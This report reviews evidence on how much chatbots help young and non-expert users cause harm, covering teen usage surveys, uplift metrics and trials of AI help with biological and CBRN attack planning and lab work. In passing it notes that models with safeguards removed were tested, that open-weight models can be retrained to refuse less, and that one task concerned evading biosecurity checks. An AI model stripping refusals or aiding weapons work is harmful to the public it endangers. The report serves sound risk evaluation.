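# Misuse of AI by young and non-expert users: the evidence on actual harm

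## What non-expert misuse means and how AI's contribution is measured

Non-expert misuse of AI is the harmful use of a widely available AI system by a person without training in the relevant field. Most of these systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they also include image generators and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks themselves. The misuse ranges from a pupil making a fake nude picture of a classmate to an amateur trying to produce a biological weapon. Serious harm has often required expertise that few people have, and fewer still want to use it to hurt anyone. If a chatbot can substitute for that expertise, more of the people who want to cause serious harm will be able to.

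It is hard to establish whether AI contributed to harm by a non-expert, because a person who consulted a chatbot and then did harm might have done the same without it. Developers also build safeguards into their products, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, so a model may contain information that an ordinary user cannot get from it.

### Minors and untrained adults

In this report, a minor is a person under 18, unless a law or study sets another age. A non-expert, or novice, is a person of any age without training in the relevant field. The overlap between the groups is large, since very few 15-year-olds have training in virology, for example. But a teenager who has written software since primary school is not a novice at programming, and an adult who works as an accountant may be a novice in both fields.

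Judgement matters a great deal when the user is a minor. When the US Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it relied on teenagers' immaturity and their susceptibility to outside pressure. Courts cannot convict a child below the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England and Wales and fourteen in Germany, and most legal systems treat older minors more leniently than adults. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of research by the UK communications regulator, reports that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as a human one. This finding is about news and does not directly show how a teenager would weigh dangerous advice.

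Untrained adults raise none of these issues. The law holds them fully responsible, and the relevant questions are how much skill they lack and how much of it AI can supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of biological risks, suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Studies define "novice" differently, and a study of "novices" with some university science may overstate what a real beginner would gain.

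The distinction also matters for policy. A company or legislature can write a rule for everyone under a certain age, even if enforcing it is harder, but nobody can write a comparable rule for everyone who has never studied chemistry.

### How many teenagers use chatbots

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. In the survey, 64% said they used chatbots. About three in ten used them every day, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Use was higher among 15- to 17-year-olds (68%) than among 13- and 14-year-olds (57%).

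Newer surveys give higher figures and include younger children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) reports on a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one.

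In November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) put use at eight in 10 among children and about two thirds among adults. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily, which works out at a little under three in ten of the online children in the sample. In May, Ofcom had put AI use among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56%, but the November figure covers chatbot use over six months by children who use the internet, so it is safer not to read the two as a trend.

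Australian children seem to use chatbots less intensively. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports in *Talking to machines* on a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of the children surveyed, 78% had used an AI assistant, but only 20% of those who had used an assistant or an AI companion did so at least daily.

None of these figures measures misuse. Teenagers mostly report ordinary uses. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which reports findings from the same Pew survey, puts searching for information at 57% and help with schoolwork at 54%. But the usage figures matter for interpreting criminal cases. If police in the United States examined the phones of a hundred teenage suspects who used AI no more than others their age, they should expect, on Pew's numbers, to find some chatbot use on more than sixty of the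 phones and daily use on about thirty, whether or not a chatbot had anything to do with any of the offences.

### From a question to a harm

For a dangerous AI answer to lead to harm, someone must intend harm, acquire the knowledge, obtain the materials, have the practical skill to use them, carry out the act and avoid detection at least until it is done. AI may make one of these steps easier and leave the rest unchanged.

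As a hypothetical example, suppose an amateur who has already decided to act has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 50% chance of obtaining the materials, a 5% chance of having enough practical skill, and a 50% chance of carrying out the plan before anyone notices. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance of success. A chatbot that raised the chance of getting the knowledge right to 80% would raise the overall chance to 1%, and one that raised it to 100% would raise the overall chance to only 1.25%. Even if advice also improved the odds of obtaining materials and avoiding notice, the overall chance could not exceed 5% unless practical skill improved.

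The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably are not. People who cannot work out what to do from written sources may well be the same people who would fail at the practical step. If so, many of the people a chatbot helps through the knowledge step will fail at the practical one, and the real gain will be less than fourfold. But a chatbot that helps users find out why an attempt failed also makes the practical step easier.

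For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says the tightest limits are physical work and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to explain in words. Large gains in information may therefore change the actual risk little without gains at the later stages too. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want evaluators to separately measure information-gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

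Other harms take far fewer steps. To make a fake nude image of a classmate, a pupil needs a photograph and a suitable program, and little else if the program does all the skilled work. Computer crime lies somewhere in between, because it needs no laboratory and an AI agent may carry out some of the steps. A finding about one type of harm is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both involve the same chatbot.

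### Uplift, baseline and two ways of comparing them

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than the same kind of person can do with other available resources. The comparison condition is called the baseline, and is usually internet access without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage AI gives a determined user over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available.

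*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several uses of the word "uplift". Work from the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses it to mean help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Company safety policies can also be vague about how much uplift counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which a model reaches when it gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" towards a weapon of mass destruction. The threshold includes a baseline, but the developer does not define how much uplift is material.

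Even when researchers agree on a definition, they can express the same result as a risk ratio or as a difference. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The difference is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points. In the following invented example, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
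|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2 points | 20 |
| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 200 |

AI helps more with the hard task when measured by the ratio, but ten times as much with the easier task when measured by the difference. Predicting how many additional harms to expect requires the difference and an estimate of how many people will try. The ratio gives the factor by which an existing risk has grown. Neither measure includes severity, and twenty extra successes at something catastrophic may matter more than two hundred at petty fraud.

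The ratio is unreliable in small samples. With fifty people in each group, 2% is one person and 4% is two, so a claim that AI "doubles" success would rest on one person. In the easier task, the same trial would have twenty successes against thirty, a gap that would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty.

Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless propose the ratio as the main measure, because it has no units and allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently. They give a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers, and they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. When the ratio compares success rates, a task at which more than 20% of people succeed unaided can never reach five, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

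The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds without AI, because it then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning that AI has made possible something the user could not do before. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a trial in which none of fifty people succeed is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and one lucky success in the AI group would be enough to trigger the warning. Reporting both success rates, with their margins of error, avoids most of this problem.

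### Would the person have managed anyway?

Every baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The person might have got the same help from a search engine, a manual or a friend.

People without much skill could borrow other people's expertise long before chatbots. In February 2000, a 15-year-old in Montreal knocked the websites of Yahoo, CNN and other large companies offline using attack programs that other people had written. Security professionals already dismissively called such users "script kiddies". If a chatbot had supplied the programs, the attack might have looked like proof of what AI can do for an untrained teenager, even though the teenager managed without one. A chatbot could make a difference by helping people who would otherwise never have found the programs or got them to run.

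In an experiment, the control group is meant to show what people can do without AI, but keeping AI away from that group has become difficult. Some researchers have limited the control group to something like the internet of 2023. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now incorporate AI and that websites contain AI-generated text. Participants may also use a commercial chatbot at home. If this help works, it improves the control group's results, and the measured uplift is too small.

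The right comparison also depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know how AI as a whole has changed the risk should compare people who have AI with people who have none. A company about to release a new model should include the models already available in its baseline, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A trial that compares the new model only with the internet cannot separate the risk that model adds, which may be almost nothing, from the risk AI as a whole has added, which may be large.

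### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Randomised controlled trials measure what people are able to do with AI. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it, so that a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose adding a condition in which the AI works alone, to find out whether the human contributed anything beyond passing on its answers. The tasks are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and the participants are volunteers without criminal intent. Few are children. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most laboratory studies will recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Applying their results to a 14-year-old is therefore guesswork. Large trials also take months, and newer models are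 in use by the time they finish. Chan and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that AI helps mainly with digital tasks rather than physical ones, but they warn against directly comparing uplift figures from studies as different as a written test and a laboratory exercise.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for a model, are much cheaper. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats them as the main input currently usable for estimating risk, alongside uplift studies and incident reports. Benchmarks test the model without its user, who may misunderstand a correct answer or never think of the right question.

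In an audit, researchers pose as users and record how a service responds. This shows what the service offers a given type of account at a given time and can reveal a safeguard failing, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have been useful. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar complaint about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model. Such exercises stop once the harmful text appears, and the reports rarely compare it with what a web search would have found.

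Court and police cases can document real incidents involving people with real intent, which no controlled trial can do, and they sometimes include a record of the conversation with the chatbot. That record may prove that the suspect asked and the chatbot answered, but not that the answer changed the outcome. Cases also over-represent people whom the police caught, who may be less competent than those who escaped notice.

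Incident counts give an idea of scale. They rise when misuse grows, but also when overall AI use grows or when journalists and police start looking for misuse. Turning a count into a rate would require knowing how many people tried to misuse AI, and those who try and fail rarely report it.

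## Trials of knowledge and planning tasks in biology and other weapons fields

In most trials of whether AI helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, participants answer technical questions or write a plan, with or without a chatbot, and specialists grade the results. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but they test only knowledge and planning.

### The trials of 2024

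RAND and OpenAI published the two earliest randomised trials within a week of each other in January 2024. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave 15 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Eight experts graded the plans on a nine-point scale. In the main comparison, the eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the four without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time. None of the plans earned a satisfactory grade.

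Each of the 12 teams in that comparison was meant to include someone with relevant experience in biology, so they were not novices. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or chatbots came last and third from last, even though they had a chatbot. No similar team worked without one, so their scores don't show whether it helped them. One of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The trial tested 2023 chatbots with their safeguards on, and a model without safeguards might have helped more.

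OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists' larger gain may reflect the model they used rather than their expertise, because only they had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

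Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were too limited to be conclusive. OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old. Later trials used stronger models, and some recruited far more people or removed the safeguards.

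### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

The clearest evidence of a large effect comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), a trial that tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. In the trial, "novice" meant someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

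The participants formed two cohorts. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects like English, psychology and film, worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on two sets of longer problems, and most did a single task under one condition. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. People in the AI condition could consult several models from 2025 and compare the answers, while those in the control condition could use ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off.

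Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points and a ratio closer to 3.5. The 4.16 figure is probably an odds ratio, as the label on its interval suggests. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and it exaggerates the ratio of their success rates.

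AI helped on seven of the eight sets. Average scores rose from 5% to 28% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and from 10% to 41% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The exception was a long virology problem, on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Everyone who attempted it had received the key scientific paper in advance, so there was less for AI to find. On one coding task, about getting past a biosecurity check, nobody in either group scored any points.

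For four of the sets, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who had worked without AI. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, including virology troubleshooting (28% against 22%), but scored lower on molecular biology (25% against 33%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 on the virology and molecular biology sets. The comparison therefore doesn't show that novices with AI can match experts who have as much time.

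The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, about twice as much as novices using such models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the loss probably came from people overruling correct answers. Models have also improved since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48% to 61% for 13 open-weight models on a newer version of the human-pathogen questions, while the models in the earlier trial averaged 41%. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger gain, if novices are willing to trust them.

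### How far to trust the result

The sample is the main weakness. Ten people produced all the results on six of the eight sets, usually with two people attempting each question. Some participants, unlike most of the public, had worked on testing or prompting language models. The ten alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of a random one, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few people found some of the questions posted in full online. These problems are unlikely to explain away a gap as large as 5% against 28%, but they make the exact size of the effect uncertain.

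*Novice Uplift*, a critical blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence. That is a fair point about what a novice could accomplish, but several of the tests were very strict. They gave credit only for answers that picked out every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and specialists scored between 22% and 33% on them. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, which is more worrying for anyone who planned to act on the answers.

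The evidence about safeguards is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract says that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" in obtaining sensitive information despite safeguards, but this is the share whose notes showed no sign of such difficulty when read by a language model. It would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards. The same automated method found mentions of AI refusals among 22% of the control participants, who were not supposed to be using AI, so its labels are not very reliable.

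*Novice Uplift* adds that most of the questions were too innocuous to set off safeguards. This seems right for many of them, but the post goes too far in calling only one set dual-use. Reflection AI says the human-pathogen questions cover pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Safeguards did have an effect on the most sensitive material. When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology problem directly to four models, two refused most or all of it.

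### Attack plans in four weapons fields

The largest trial of attack planning comes from Amazon, which tested one of its own models before release. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts and assigned each to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) scenario. For the first three fields, non-experts had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education from these fields because they considered such people unable to act on a model's guidance. Most 15-year-olds would therefore not have qualified for them. The nuclear scenario, which concerned smuggling, had no minimum education requirement.

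The first of three groups wrote a plan in six hours with only a search engine, and the second wrote a plan in the same time with the model. The third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and spent four hours revising it with the model on the second day. This design measures the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI.

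An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. The same measure had to meet both criteria twice, once for plans written from scratch and once for revised plans. This strict rule makes false positives unlikely, but it makes a real effect easier to miss.

Only the radiological plans passed.

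| Field | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery, AI-assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The last column gives the lower of the two expert panels' average estimates. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level more often in the chemical field than in any other, but the scientific quality of the plans there did not measurably improve.

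Gupta and colleagues also compared the plans' estimated chances of success with the success rates of past plots, and the radiological plans again exceeded the threshold. This comparison is weaker evidence because the threshold varied widely between fields. For delivering a weapon, it was 7% in the radiological field, where 3 of 42 known plots had got that far, and 55% in the chemical field. The radiological plans would have fallen far short of the chemical threshold.

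Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses the trial had exposed, and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues say that a retest with the same framework found the model below the thresholds. They give no scores or number of participants for the retest, so readers cannot tell how far below the thresholds it fell. The outcome does suggest that the original finding applied to the model before these changes, and that users of the released product would get less help.

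### Developers' own trials

Amazon's trial is unusually large. Developers usually report smaller ones in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Anthropic has run several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other group also used a version of Claude, the company's model, without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that the groups had eight to ten people and that the consulting firm Deloitte did the grading. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other developers it examined, although its table leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial.

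In 2025, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier trials. These ratios are sizeable, but the groups were so small that one or two unusually able participants could account for much of the difference. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company as calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". That seems reasonable, since the result was too large to dismiss even though it was too uncertain to prove a danger.

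Anthropic's later trials, described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, used 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable. It is hard to say what this implies for novices, who are less able to notice when a model is wrong.

Some developers judge a new model partly against models that people can already use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already generally available. In November, Reflection AI ran a trial to make a similar comparison for its model Beam. Twenty people with no scientific education, and no education beyond undergraduate level, had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory procedure relevant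 to biological weapons. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. No group used only the internet.

Nine of the ten novices using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi scored zero after five hours. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial cannot establish this because it had no internet-only group.

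The one high score deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because the concern in this field is rare successes, and an average or median is a poor guide to them. With one high score among 20 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. It would take a much larger trial to find out whether that participant was lucky, unusually talented or an example of something that happens regularly.

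Beam's lower average may also be due more to its refusals than to a lack of knowledge. In a separate test, it refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Because Beam is open-weight, a user with some technical skill could retrain it to refuse less.

### Why the results are hard to compare

It would be convenient to line these trials up by date and read off a trend. The table shows why that does not work.

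| Trial | Least trained participants | Time allowed | Compared with | What graders scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams with little experience of biology | Up to 80 hours each | Internet, but only for more experienced teams | A full plan |
| OpenAI | Students with at least one university biology course | 5 hours | Internet | Five written tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Web search without AI summaries | Right and wrong answers, and longer problems |
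| Gupta and colleagues | People with one college-level course, or none for the nuclear field | 6 hours, plus 4 for revision | Search engine | A full plan |
| Reflection AI | People with no scientific education | 5 hours | Another AI model | A laboratory plan |

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect in biology, and Gupta and colleagues found no material effect. Both results can be true, because answering a set question correctly takes a different skill from putting together a plan in which every part has to work. The studies also differed in their models and novices.

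Whether a trial's result raises concern depends as much on the threshold as on the trial's design. The gain of 12 percentage points in the trial by Zhang and colleagues meets Amazon's threshold of a tenth of the scale, but would fall short of the fivefold ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. No trial has shown whether either threshold corresponds to an actual increase in attacks.

### What a graded plan leaves out

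None of the participants carried out a plan, so every grade is a specialist's opinion about what would have happened. In Amazon's trial, the graders rated each stage as though all the earlier ones had succeeded. This makes the ratings easier to analyse, but a plan can score reasonably well at every stage and still be unlikely to work as a whole. The graders' separate estimates for whole plans address that problem, but they cannot be checked against real outcomes either.

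Writing style may also affect the grades. OpenAI noted that language models tend to produce long answers full of relevant detail, while people who search the web often leave out details they have found. Graders may reward the longer text even if they don't know which group a participant was in. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from how the plans were written rather than from any improvement in what participants understood or could do.

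Attacks with biological weapons are very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which 36 used biological weapons. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. Such attacks may be rare because few terrorists wanted to use these weapons, but the death toll suggests that those who tried found it difficult. A written plan tests only the planning stage, so measuring practical skill requires a laboratory trial, such as the one by Hong and colleagues with 153 novices.

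The desk format can also make AI look less useful than it is. Participants have hours or days, while someone determined to cause harm could spend months. More importantly, the task ends when participants submit a plan, so these trials don't measure how much a chatbot could help a real attacker who described a failed first attempt and asked what to change.

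## Trials in working biology laboratories

Few researchers have measured how much AI helps people carry out experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far, with 153 novices. "LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

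### How the trial worked

The novices in this trial were all 18 or older and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many probably knew some theory.

In the summer of 2025, participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so refusals should have hindered participants less than they hinder the public. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before the random assignment.

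The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last was measuring RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

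### What the participants managed

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
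|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence. But the AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner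 and in fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with this task.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because each step builds on the one before, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

### What the result rules out

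After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI raises the chance of success.

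The interval includes a doubling but ends well below the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as a threshold. The estimate is also an average, so it provides little evidence on whether a few unusual people gained far more than the rest.

The result for all three core tasks is much less certain, because only nine people completed them. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the trial is weak evidence against a doubling and somewhat better evidence against a tripling.

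The few people who finished seem to have been good at all the tasks. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If the two successes were unrelated, one or two people would be expected to manage both, but at least five did. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at growing cells, while the amount of chatbot use did not. For tasks this difficult, a person's ability may matter more than access to a 2025 chatbot.

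The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project. But they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum.

### What forecasters had expected

Most experts had expected AI to help more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the results, the median respondent predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

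The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking. The ratio between the virologists' two medians was only 1.3, close to the statistical model's later estimate for the core tasks. They seem mainly to have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the results, but rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double their initial estimate of the risk, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain. For a real repeat, they expected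 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model older than any of those named above.

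Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap narrowed after a second attempt. The paper's text and results table differ on how many people in the internet group succeeded the second time, but the table shows that tests eventually confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

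Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. The numbers are therefore very weak evidence of the size of any uplift.

In preliminary sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found this version distracting and went back to text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the button problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down.

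### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results that appear more worrying in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

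This was a writing task, so it belongs with the planning trials rather than with the work of Hong and colleagues. The figure is an odds ratio, and AISI does not give the success rates behind it. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the rate with AI would be about 34%. If 50% did, it would be about 82%. AISI had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory, but it does not say that the non-experts carried them out.

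AISI also says that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical laboratory experiments) with access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, number of participants or results for a comparison group, and there appears to be no later edition that does. The heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more determined. Hong and colleagues, who published their figures, found no clear link between heavier use and success.

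### Why high test scores did not carry over

The models in the Active Site trial were already very good at answering biology questions. In a post for the research organisation METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did much better on computer-based biology tasks with help from AI. Yet participants in the trial who could consult o3 every day were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who could not.

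The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. Someone growing cells has to keep them free of contamination through many small hand movements and judge by eye whether they look healthy. A reader can get a correct description of both skills from a chatbot and still be unable to do either. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys such skills better than text does. That seems plausible, but the ranking slightly understates the value of AI because the AI group's votes could be split between several models, while YouTube was counted as a single site.

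Novices also have trouble getting good help from a model. AISI reports that by mid-2025 models could beat experts at answering troubleshooting questions based on photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

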